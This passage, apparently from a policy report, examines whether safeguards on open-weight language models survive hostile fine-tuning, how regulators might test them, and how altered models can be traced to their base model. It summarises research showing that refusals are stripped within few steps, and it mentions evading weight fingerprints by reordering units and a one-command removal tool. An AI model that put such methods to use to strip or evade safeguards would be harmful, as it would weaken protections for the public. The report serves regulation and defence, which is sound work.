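Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues extended the idea to large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), with a method called TAR. They found that a model trained with the earlier objective learned to disrupt only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered. They changed the objective so that the disruption lasted throughout the simulation. They tested the method against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

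O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison because training it was resource-intensive and delicate. They also cited two other groups that had found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent. Task blocking and TAR are now mainly of historical interest, though several newer defences also train a model against simulated attacks.

### What independent tests have confirmed

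The August 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences report much greater resistance to fine-tuning than other researchers can reproduce. Inventors often claim that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at best, and attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps. Much of this evidence dates from 2025, when an earlier version of the review appeared.

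The gap may be somewhat narrower than it looks, because examples and steps are different units. Training software usually processes a batch of examples in each step, so 300 steps with batches of 16 would cover 4,800 examples. Neither unit is a good measure of effort. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, software and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

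In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which included special defences, to the same nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most successful. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

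Every model failed, with the most successful attack on each producing a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial. After one form of hostile fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though by less, which supports the earlier concern about firms that weaken safeguards by accident.

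Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They did not formally rank the defences, but their results allow a rough comparison.

| Defence | Average harmfulness score after hostile tampering |
|---|---|
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model on two of the three models |
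| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher, although the Llama models lost most of their general ability |

TAR's small advantage is less attractive because the protected model lost general ability. A model that TAR's inventors had protected and released scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected original. Some of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

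Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. On one model, Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defence they tried. This matters for drafting a legal test because a developer could describe the same safeguard as excellent or useless, depending on the strength of the attack used to test it.

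TamperBench has two important limits. It measures whether a model's answers to harmful requests are convincing, not whether they are correct. It also concentrates on defences that preserve refusals and does not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge altogether.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested models of that second kind. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, used another model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. They then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. In the strictest version, they discarded all such documents, about 8% of the main dataset. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less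 than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood. They also performed normally on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the dangerous knowledge, although it quickly defeated a leading defence added after training.

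These numbers come from the researchers' own attacks, and outsiders have yet to confirm them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks might work better. Their models were also small and less capable than others of the same size. It is unclear whether a larger model could infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data.

As noted, a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this in an unmodified model. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker who can find those documents still needs the model's help to understand them.

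Filtering also appears to work for specific facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can learn to be offensive from almost any text. The company in the ransomware example would therefore gain little by deleting text in which people agree to commit crimes.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction and found no substantial difference in biological ability. If a statute required developers only to "filter" their data, they could comply with a measure that had no visible effect.

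### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Few developers publish tampering evaluations. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how dangerous its model could become after hostile fine-tuning. None of the ten reported training its model to resist tampering, and neither did the developers of the image and video generators in the survey. Some may have done such work without publishing it. The survey used download figures from October 2025. Z.AI, one of the ten organisations, has since helped to write the framework that describes these evaluations as necessary.

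Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it.

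OpenAI compared the altered version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. That level is for models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In cybersecurity it did no better than o3, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. In further biology tests by an outside organisation, SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average.

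According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

They also estimated marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already did about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. They did not try to make the rival models more dangerous, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But an attacker with better data or more elaborate tools might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

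This is the best published example of a developer testing an open model against a well-funded attacker, but it does not demonstrate tamper resistance, because the safeguards failed. OpenAI considered the release acceptable because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous without them. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach the High level if progress continues. A developer could not then use the same argument, and would need either a safeguard that held or to keep the weights private.

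### A sample specification

The UK AI Security Institute regards testing a model's worst-case capabilities under hostile fine-tuning as a crucial step before an open release. To turn such a test into a legal requirement, a legislature or regulator would have to settle five matters: the harmful task, the permitted kinds of tampering, the tester's budget, how much of the harmful capability an attacker may recover, and how much useful performance the model may lose in the process. A clause covering them might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

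> A developer may publish a model's weights only if an approved independent tester certifies that the model has passed the following test. (1) The harmful task is solving laboratory problems involving the pathogens in Schedule A. The tester measures performance with 200 confidential questions that require written answers. (2) The tester may fine-tune the model, merge it with other models, and edit, delete or compress its weights, in any combination. The tester may also give the altered model a search tool. (3) The tester may spend up to $50,000 on computing, data and staff. Anything already available to the public at no charge does not count toward this limit. (4) The model fails if an altered version scores at least 10 percentage points higher than non-experts who have a search engine but no AI model. (5) An altered version counts only if it keeps at least 90% of the original model's score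 on a published test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Suppose non-experts with a search engine answer 20% of the questions correctly. An altered model then fails if it reaches 30% on those questions. The original model scores 60% on the general test, so an altered version must score at least 54% to count. The tester produces three altered versions.

| Altered version | General test | Harmful task | Outcome |
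|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 24% | Counts, but stays below the limit |
| B | 40% | 45% | Does not count, because it lost too much general ability |
| C | 55% | 34% | Counts, so the developer may not publish the weights |

Clause 1 specifies written answers because multiple-choice tests are easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option biology test, where random guessing would score about 25%. They had to remove many questions before the test measured knowledge. The questions also need to be confidential, or developers could train their models to fail them.

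Clause 2 covers a wide range of tampering because of a weakness in the research. Casper and colleagues note that most studies test only fine-tuning, although merging, deleting parameters and compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards. If the law named only fine-tuning, a developer could pass the test with a safeguard that one of those other changes would remove.

Clause 2 also permits a search tool, and the comparison in clause 4 offsets any unfairness this might cause to a developer that had carefully filtered its training data. A model has an advantage over a non-expert only if it does more than repeat what that person could find online, for example by combining scattered information into a workable answer. The comparison is also more realistic than the one with random weights, though regulators would have to pay for human trials and repeat them as search engines improved.

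A budget in dollars is better than a number of steps, but it is hard to calculate. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The data, a set of training documents and tests covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, cost its creators more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and genuinely dangerous data could be even harder to obtain.

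The tester's costs therefore depend on whether someone has already published suitable data. If the tester had to pay the original cost of producing the data, a model might pass the $50,000 test even though a real attacker could download the same data and defeat its safeguards for $100. For this reason, clause 3 assigns no cost to free material.

The 10% limit in Clause 5 comes from TamperBench. Without a limit, some attacks there produced models that complied with every request but had lost much of their general knowledge. In one case, accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may look dangerous if the tester measures only how often it complies.

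The sample clause measures correct answers, so it needs that protection less. Version B is the best of the three at the harmful task, and someone planning an attack would not care if it had forgotten history and law. Hossain and colleagues say that preserving general ability may not be necessary for every successful attack. A legislature should probably drop clause 5 when the harmful test is good enough to use alone, and keep it when testers can measure only a model's willingness to comply.

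Chance also affects the result. If an altered model would correctly answer 30% of all questions of this kind, its score on a random set of 200 would usually fall between about 24% and 36%. A tester who creates dozens of versions and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is partly luck. The rule should therefore require the tester to check the best version on fresh questions, and it should specify how to treat a result close to the limit.

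No published result shows a highly capable model passing such a test because of its safeguards. Safeguards added after training usually fail at a tiny fraction of the $50,000 budget. Filtering training data is more promising for biology, but nobody has shown that it works for a leading model against a tester with that budget. For now, the models most likely to pass are those that lack the dangerous capability to begin with, as OpenAI concluded was true of gpt-oss.

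### Republication

If one person spends $50,000 removing a model's safeguards and publishes the altered weights, the next user pays nothing for the removal, so the expense is a weaker obstacle to most criminals than it seems.

The budget in a legal test should therefore reflect the best-funded person who is likely to publish a modified model, not the typical person who would misuse it. If modifying a model cost $1 million instead of $50,000, many people could no longer afford to do it, but a single person who could might release the altered model to everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared some models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

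Republished data could do even more damage than republished weights, because an altered model undermines the safeguards of only the model it came from. A good dataset for restoring dangerous knowledge could help people defeat every later model that relies on filtering the same subject, for little more than the cost of computing. If a group spent $200,000 assembling such data and posted it online, the next developer to submit a filtered model would face a much harder test under clause 3 than the previous developer did, even though its model was no worse.

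Supporters of a resistance duty can still argue that making removal expensive is worthwhile, because some of those who can afford it will not share the result. A government that has secretly adapted a model for espionage has little reason to release it, and a criminal group may prefer to sell access. Sharing is also less likely when the adaptation restores a specific dangerous skill than when it removes refusals in general. Many people want an uncensored model for ordinary reasons, so someone will probably pay to make one and share it. Far fewer people would spend $50,000 teaching a model about pathogens and then publish the model, which would be evidence of what they had done.

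Delay is also useful because if an altered version takes a year to appear, defenders have a year to prepare, and the model may no longer be among the most capable available. For these reasons, tamper resistance is more useful for guarding rare and dangerous capabilities than for preserving refusals that many people want to remove. A certificate issued before release would still become unreliable once an altered version was public, so the law would need to provide for repeat testing after release.

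### A fixed limit, the state of the art or disclosure

In the worked example, Version C scored 34% on the harmful task, above the 30% limit. The kind of rule the legislature adopts determines whether the developer may publish its model.

Under a fixed limit, the developer may not publish the weights, whatever it did to protect them. This is the clearest rule and treats all developers alike, but its numbers would need regular revision. As computing becomes cheaper and attack software improves, $50,000 will buy a stronger attack, so the test would become stricter without any decision by the legislature.

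Under a "state of the art" standard, a developer must use the best protection available. The developer of the model behind version C might meet this standard despite the result, since no known technique would reliably have prevented that result. The EU ban on sexual imagery already takes this approach to whether safeguards are adequate, but it limits the duty to outcomes that arise "without significant technical modification".

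It is hard to decide which methods count as the state of the art. In 2024, a regulator reading the research might have concluded that TAR did. In later tests, a model protected with TAR lost more than half its score on general questions and was only slightly more resistant to tampering. The evidence for filtering is stronger, but it covers only small models and particular subjects, and a developer with a finished model would have to train a new one to use filtering. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by having a regulator publish a list, which would be short at present, of methods that outside testers had confirmed. The list would include the sizes of model each method suits and how much it reduces useful performance.

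Such a standard is more realistic for accidental weakening. Filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge when researchers fine-tuned them on harmless text. In the TamperBench trials, a Llama model with one of the defences had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 without the defence. The standard could reasonably require a developer to show that its safeguards survive ordinary changes, such as those a hospital software firm might make, even if they cannot stop an attacker.

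Under a duty to test and disclose, the developer could publish the model as long as it reported the 34%. OpenAI has shown that a large developer can run such a test before release, and TamperBench provides free software that others can use. Developers could comply without inventing a better safeguard. Their reports would also show legislators how released models perform, which legislators need to know to set a sensible fixed limit later.

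A disclosure rule would still need most of the sample specification. Booster looked strong against a weak attack but failed against a serious one, so a developer that chose its own test could report a reassuring number without lying. The law would have to set a minimum budget and range of tampering attacks, and require developers to report the worst result they found. It could spare small developers some expense by exempting models that lack dangerous capabilities even with their safeguards removed.

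Developers might object that publishing the results would help attackers. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by describing their methods only in general terms and keeping the altered weights private. A statute could similarly make the scores public but give the technical details only to the regulator. Attackers could still use the scores to identify the model most worth altering, but hosts could use them to decide whether to distribute a model, and defenders could use them to decide what to prepare for.

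## Whether a harmful model can be traced to its base model and its modifier

Anyone who wants to retest an altered model after release, or to sue over what it did, has to trace it to a particular base model. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make such tracing possible. In the ransomware example, an investigator would have to identify the base model, who changed it, and whether the ability to write ransomware came from the original or the change. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

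The investigator also needs a model to examine. The hospital has a copy of the ransomware, but a program doesn't contain the weights of the model that wrote it. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot trace specific instances of misuse to a source. Most of the available tests can be run only if police seize the criminals' computers or somebody finds the altered model on a public site.

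### Comparing the weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights, and fine-tuning usually changes the trained weights only slightly. A derivative therefore has individual weights similar to those of its base model, whereas two models with different random starting weights lack this similarity, even if they learned from the same text. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, checked this by training four small models from two sets of random starting weights on two datasets. Their test matched only the models that shared starting weights.

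The simplest test is to calculate the cosine similarity between the weights at the same positions in two models. The result is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that does this with a sample of the weights, so it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

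Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights to different positions without changing how the model behaves. Several tests therefore use singular values, which describe how strongly a block of weights amplifies its inputs and stay the same when the block is reordered or rotated. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tested this approach on 55 pairs of models, including derivatives made by merging models, deleting parameters or adding new components.

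Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used a cruder measure that became central to a dispute over a Huawei model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights, which relate the words in a text to each other. These values form a curve from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, they rescaled both curves and calculated the correlation between them.

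Zhang and Goldstein's own method starts with the table of numbers that a model uses to represent each token. It finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, then measures how close that rotation is to a simple reordering. For unrelated models the rotation should be random, so they can estimate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so close a match:

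> p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here n is how many numbers represent each token, c measures how well the tables line up, and n! allows for all the orderings the test considers. In one trial, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the table of a small Qwen model and retrained the model with a different vocabulary on 12 billion tokens. The test found no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens, but by 3.3 billion the match was clear. With n at 896 and a final c of 325.9, the p-value was about 10^−20,800.

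They also compared five methods on LeaFBench, a collection of related and unrelated models built by another group. The table gives the share of true derivatives each method found when the threshold allowed false matches for 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | True derivatives found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the model's training signals respond to small changes in the input | 37.4% |
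| REEF | Internal activity when both models read the same text | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Weights, mainly their direction | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Curves of standard deviations | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Alignment of token tables | 100% |

Perfect scores on small benchmarks don't establish a very low error rate. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right base model for all 13 derivatives in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. But a tool with a false-match rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of making no false matches among 107 independent pairs. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a false match.

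The tool also missed SOLAR-10.7B, a real derivative of Mistral-7B that the tool's developers had excluded from that test. It found no match because SOLAR has 48 layers and Mistral has 32, and the tool cannot align models with different numbers of layers. Zhang and Goldstein's method correctly worked out that SOLAR combines Mistral's first 24 layers with its last 24.

A merged model is made from several parent models. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the recipe, they recovered proportions of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, compared with the true 36%, 34% and 30%. However, their tool did not certify Monarch as a merge, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The tool also needs a list of likely parents.

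None of these weight comparisons can detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. A determined modifier may also be able to disguise a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and Zhang and Goldstein accept that some combinations of changes might escape their test.

### Comparing the answers

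If a company offers a model only through an online service, outsiders cannot inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the tester sends many varied, randomly chosen prompts to both models and measures how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester needs to know how much agreement to expect by coincidence. The tester then uses a statistical test to check whether the suspect and its supposed parent agree more than that. No fixed percentage of matching answers proves derivation, because heavier fine-tuning leaves the two models with less in common.

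*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs rather than its finished answers, so an investigator could use the method only if the service revealed those probabilities. The paper's benchmark covers 34 public models from families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Baichuan.

A model's behaviour is probably weaker evidence of its origin than its weights. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, the two methods that run the models found far fewer derivatives than the three that only examine the weights, even though those two also had access to the models' internals. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

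Unusual knowledge shared by two models is more convincing evidence of copying, because independent teams would be unlikely to teach their models the same obscure material. In June 2024, critics accused the Llama3-V project of copying the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included questions asking for the modern equivalents of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the copying as established.

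### Marks planted before release

A developer can prepare for a dispute by planting an identifying mark in the model, often called a fingerprint or watermark. One common method is to train the model to give a particular, otherwise unlikely answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives that answer, it probably came from the marked model. Developers can also hide a pattern of small changes in the weights. Watermarks that software adds during text generation are less useful for open models because, as Casper and colleagues note, users can disable that software.

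*KinGuard* (2026) tested several fingerprints by fine-tuning marked models on three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. Of the older kinds, Chain & Hash disappeared entirely and IF-SFT became unreliable. Both also faded quickly when the researchers merged a marked Llama 2 model with a model specialised in mathematics. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which relies on knowledge of a subject instead of a trigger phrase, still worked nearly 100% of the time after all four kinds of merging.

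*CTCC* (2025) used the same three datasets and also claimed better survival than earlier methods. It found that ProFlingo, a rival method whose fingerprints had survived merging and fine-tuning moderately well, did badly when researchers deleted some of the model's parameters. So a fingerprint may survive one kind of change but not another.

In both papers, the inventors tested their own methods. Inventors of tamper-resistant safeguards have often claimed more durability than outsiders could confirm. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks for attributing a model's output became undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or deletion of parameters. None of the model documentation they surveyed mentioned a technique for tracing a model's origin, so many existing models may contain no planted mark.

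A mark is also convincing only if the developer can prove that it planted the mark before release. Otherwise, someone could find a prompt that produces an odd answer from another company's model and present it as their own secret mark. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists such false claims among the weaknesses of existing fingerprints. To help prove when it planted the mark, a developer could deposit the prompt with a third party before release. But revealing the prompt in court would show the next modifier what to remove.

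### What a match is worth

Suppose a regulator scans a million models, 100 of which are derived from the company's model. The test detects 95% of the derivatives and wrongly matches 0.1% of the other models.

| | True derivatives | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Number scanned | 100 | 999,900 |
| Number matched | 95 | About 1,000 |

Only 95 of about 1,095 matches are correct, so a match with no other evidence is right about 9% of the time. The test is accurate, but it checks so many unrelated models that even a tiny error rate produces more false matches than true ones. At the 1% error rate in the LeaFBench table, the regulator would get about 10,000 false matches. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, so a scan of the whole site could produce even more.

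The same match is much stronger evidence when an investigator already has a reason to suspect a particular model. If police had narrowed the search to ten files, exactly one of which was a derivative, the test would produce 0.95 true matches and 0.009 false ones on average, so a match would be right about 99% of the time. A second test on the 1,095 matches from the scan would leave about 90 true matches and one false match if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. Two tests that examine the same weights may well make the same mistakes, though, so the improvement would be smaller.

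Zhang and Goldstein's tiny p-values suggest that chance matches need not be the main problem for the best weight comparisons. The greater risk may be that two models are related, but not in the way the investigator assumes. If the company had built its model on someone else's, a suspect model might match it because both descend from that earlier model. Zhang and Goldstein say their method cannot determine which of two relatives a third model is closer to. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when it cannot separate two closely related base models, such as different versions of Mistral-7B.

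### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute shows how much a high score can leave open to argument. On 30 June, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had developed and trained on its own Ascend chips. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published Yoon and colleagues' paper, which alleged that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, by expanding it into a larger model with many specialised parts and then training it further.

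Yoon and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves. The correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 across four types of attention weights, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves kept much of their shape when Alibaba openly upcycled one of its own models. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, that the accusers also cited as evidence a copyright notice for Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

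Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported, and said it had followed the licences.

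That acknowledgement and the copyright notice concern software. A company can use Alibaba's published code and still train its own weights from scratch, so neither establishes that Huawei copied the model.

The correlation is better evidence, but it stands out less than the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests. Yoon and colleagues found values of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models that Alibaba trained separately. Each curve also has only one point per layer, so the comparison reduces billions of weights to short lists of numbers. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested this measure in *Who Built This Model?* as part of a study of more than 110 pairs. Models with a common base scored high, but the scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series.

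The measure's strong result on LeaFBench supports HonestAGI's side and makes derivation a serious possibility, but nobody has settled the matter publicly. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that someone had deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of unclear origin. Huawei's training records, including copies of the weights from early in training, would be better evidence for either side than another similarity score.

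### Who made the change

Even when an investigator is certain which base model was used, there can be very many suspects, because popular models have so many derivatives. Weights contain no record of who trained them, so the investigator needs other evidence to identify who modified the model.

Hugging Face lets uploaders declare a base model, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research showing that over 60% of the site's models document no parent model. Licence clauses that require a derivative to name its base model can improve these records only if people obey them. Even a truthful declaration covers only the model's ancestry and identifies an account, which may not belong to the person who did the training.

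Upload records are more useful to police. A host knows which account published a file and when, and may hold an email address and the IP addresses the person connected from. But the uploader may have used a false name and hidden their connection, or may only have copied a file that someone else had altered. BitTorrent has no central account records to request. If the ransomware group fine-tuned the model again on its own machines, no host would have a record of that change.

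A signed history could fill some of these gaps. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one number. The developer then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is genuine. A modifier adds a signed record containing the hash of the parent model, a description of the change and the hash of the result. Anyone who downloads the derivative can follow these records back to the original.

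The hospital software firm could use such a history to show which version it had released and that someone else had altered it later. However, a signature only identifies a key, so somebody still has to check who owns it. The description of the change could also be false. Someone planning a crime can leave out the history, and the model will run just as well without it.

Casper and colleagues discuss a stronger form of record called proof of training, which uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model in a particular way. A modifier could use it to prove, without revealing the data, that a dataset excluded certain harmful material. But generating such proofs for large training runs currently takes far too much computing power, and many safety procedures are hard to express in a form that software can verify. Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful in niche applications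 at best.

### What supplied the harmful capability

Suppose the investigator identifies both the company that released the base model and the modifier. The company argues that the modifier gave the model the ability to write ransomware, and the modifier replies that the model already had this ability but refused such requests. Comparing the weights cannot resolve this, because a small change can uncover an existing ability or add a new one.

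The investigator can test the original model and the derivative, then apply the same modification to another base model with similar general ability but little knowledge of malware. The invented numbers below show the share of a set of ransomware tasks that each model completes.

| Base model | Before the modification | After the modification |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 2% | 60% |
| The comparison model | 2% | 15% |

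The modification added 58 percentage points to the company's model but only 13 to the comparison model. This suggests that most of the derivative's ability depended on something already in the company's model. If the comparison model had risen to 58%, nearly all of the ability would have come from the modifier's data, and many other base models would have served the criminals just as well.

That conclusion could be wrong if the comparison model also had a hidden ability to write malware. To check, the investigator could remove the refusals from both original models using training data that contains no malware, and test them again. A model that then completed 55% of the tasks must have had most of the ability all along. OpenAI also removed the refusals first when it tested gpt-oss.

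The choice of comparison model could decide the result. A weak model might gain little from the modification because it programs badly, which would make the company's model look more to blame. If the comparison model already knew a lot about malware, the company's model would look less to blame. The fairest comparison would be with an otherwise identical model trained without malware data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to this for biology, but few companies would pay to train a large model twice in case of a lawsuit.

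The investigator would also need to reproduce the modification, but the modifier may be the only one who has the training data. Subtracting the original model's weights from the derivative's isolates the numerical change, but adding that change to another model makes sense only if that model is closely related to the original. A closely related model probably has the same hidden abilities as the original, so it would be a poor comparison.

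Merged models are also difficult to trace, because a parent that contributed 30% of the weights might have contributed all of the skill in writing malware. The investigator would have to test each parent separately and then test the merge without that parent. Even a well-designed experiment may show that neither the base model nor the modification was enough alone to make the model harmful. In the invented example, the comparison model's 13-point gain does not measure the modifier's share of the blame, because the company's model completed only 2% of the tasks before it was modified.

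## Whether compliance can be checked after release

Investigators usually start tracing a model after it has caused harm, but regulators would rather learn earlier whether people are following the rules. Compliance can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own checking procedure: that the published file is the one a tester approved, that its safeguards still meet the standard against newer attacks, that recipients keep to the terms, or that hosts act on harmful derivatives they know about.

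### Whether the published file is the tested one

The easiest thing to check is whether the released files match the ones that were tested. The tester lists a hash of every file in the release in a signed certificate, and anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and compare them. Hugging Face already displays a hash for each large file, so a regulator could check every certified model daily. The list should include supporting files as well as the weights. Many models come with a template that adds instructions to each user's message, and someone could change how the model behaves by editing the template alone.

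A hash can confirm only that a file is an exact copy of the tested model. People often compress a model so that it runs on a laptop, which changes the hash even though the model behaves much as before, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone removed the safeguards. Matching hashes also don't show that the test was adequate.

A second evaluator must be able to repeat the test to check it. The results will rarely be identical, because fine-tuning software shuffles its data at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. The first evaluator can record the software and settings, and the certificate can state how far a repeat result may differ. Without this information, two honest evaluators might disagree, because researchers have no standard procedure for tampering evaluations. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure attacks variously in tokens, steps, computing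 power or effort.

### Whether the safeguards still hold

Attacks on published weights improve even though the weights stay the same. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting when the developer changes something, which doesn't cover unchanged models. A legislature would need other triggers for retesting, such as a fixed date, a new tampering method or the publication of data that restores a subject filtered out of the training data.

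A test result can go out of date quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, describes a tool released in late 2025 that reduced safeguard removal to a single command. Removal had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. An expert tester could probably have defeated the same safeguards without the tool, so the worst result a tester could produce may not have changed. But removal became much easier, so if the legal test limits the tester's budget, a model that passed before the tool's release could fail afterward.

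The evaluator should be independent, because a developer has reason to prefer weak attacks. An outside evaluator can download and test an open-weight model without the permission it would need to fine-tune a closed one. However, a pass means only that the chosen attacks failed, and Casper and colleagues report that no existing test framework covers the full range of attacks. Retesting the original model also doesn't show whether the derivatives that many people use are still resistant.

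### Whether deployers keep to the terms

A statute or contract could give an auditor the right to inspect commercial deployers. At the hospital software firm, the auditor would ask which models the firm runs, how it has fine-tuned them and whether it repeated the safety tests afterwards. The auditor would then compare the hashes of the files on the firm's servers with its records. Logs of real conversations would also be useful evidence, but they contain patients' details, so the auditor might have to read a sample on the premises.

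Remote attestation could replace some of the auditor's visits. When the server loads the model, a protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the software and weights. It signs that hash, together with a random number the auditor has just sent, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents the firm from reusing an old answer. The auditor checks the signature and looks up the hash on a list of approved models. Some data-centre chips already have the hardware for this. However, the firm would have to register a new hash every time it fine-tuned its model.

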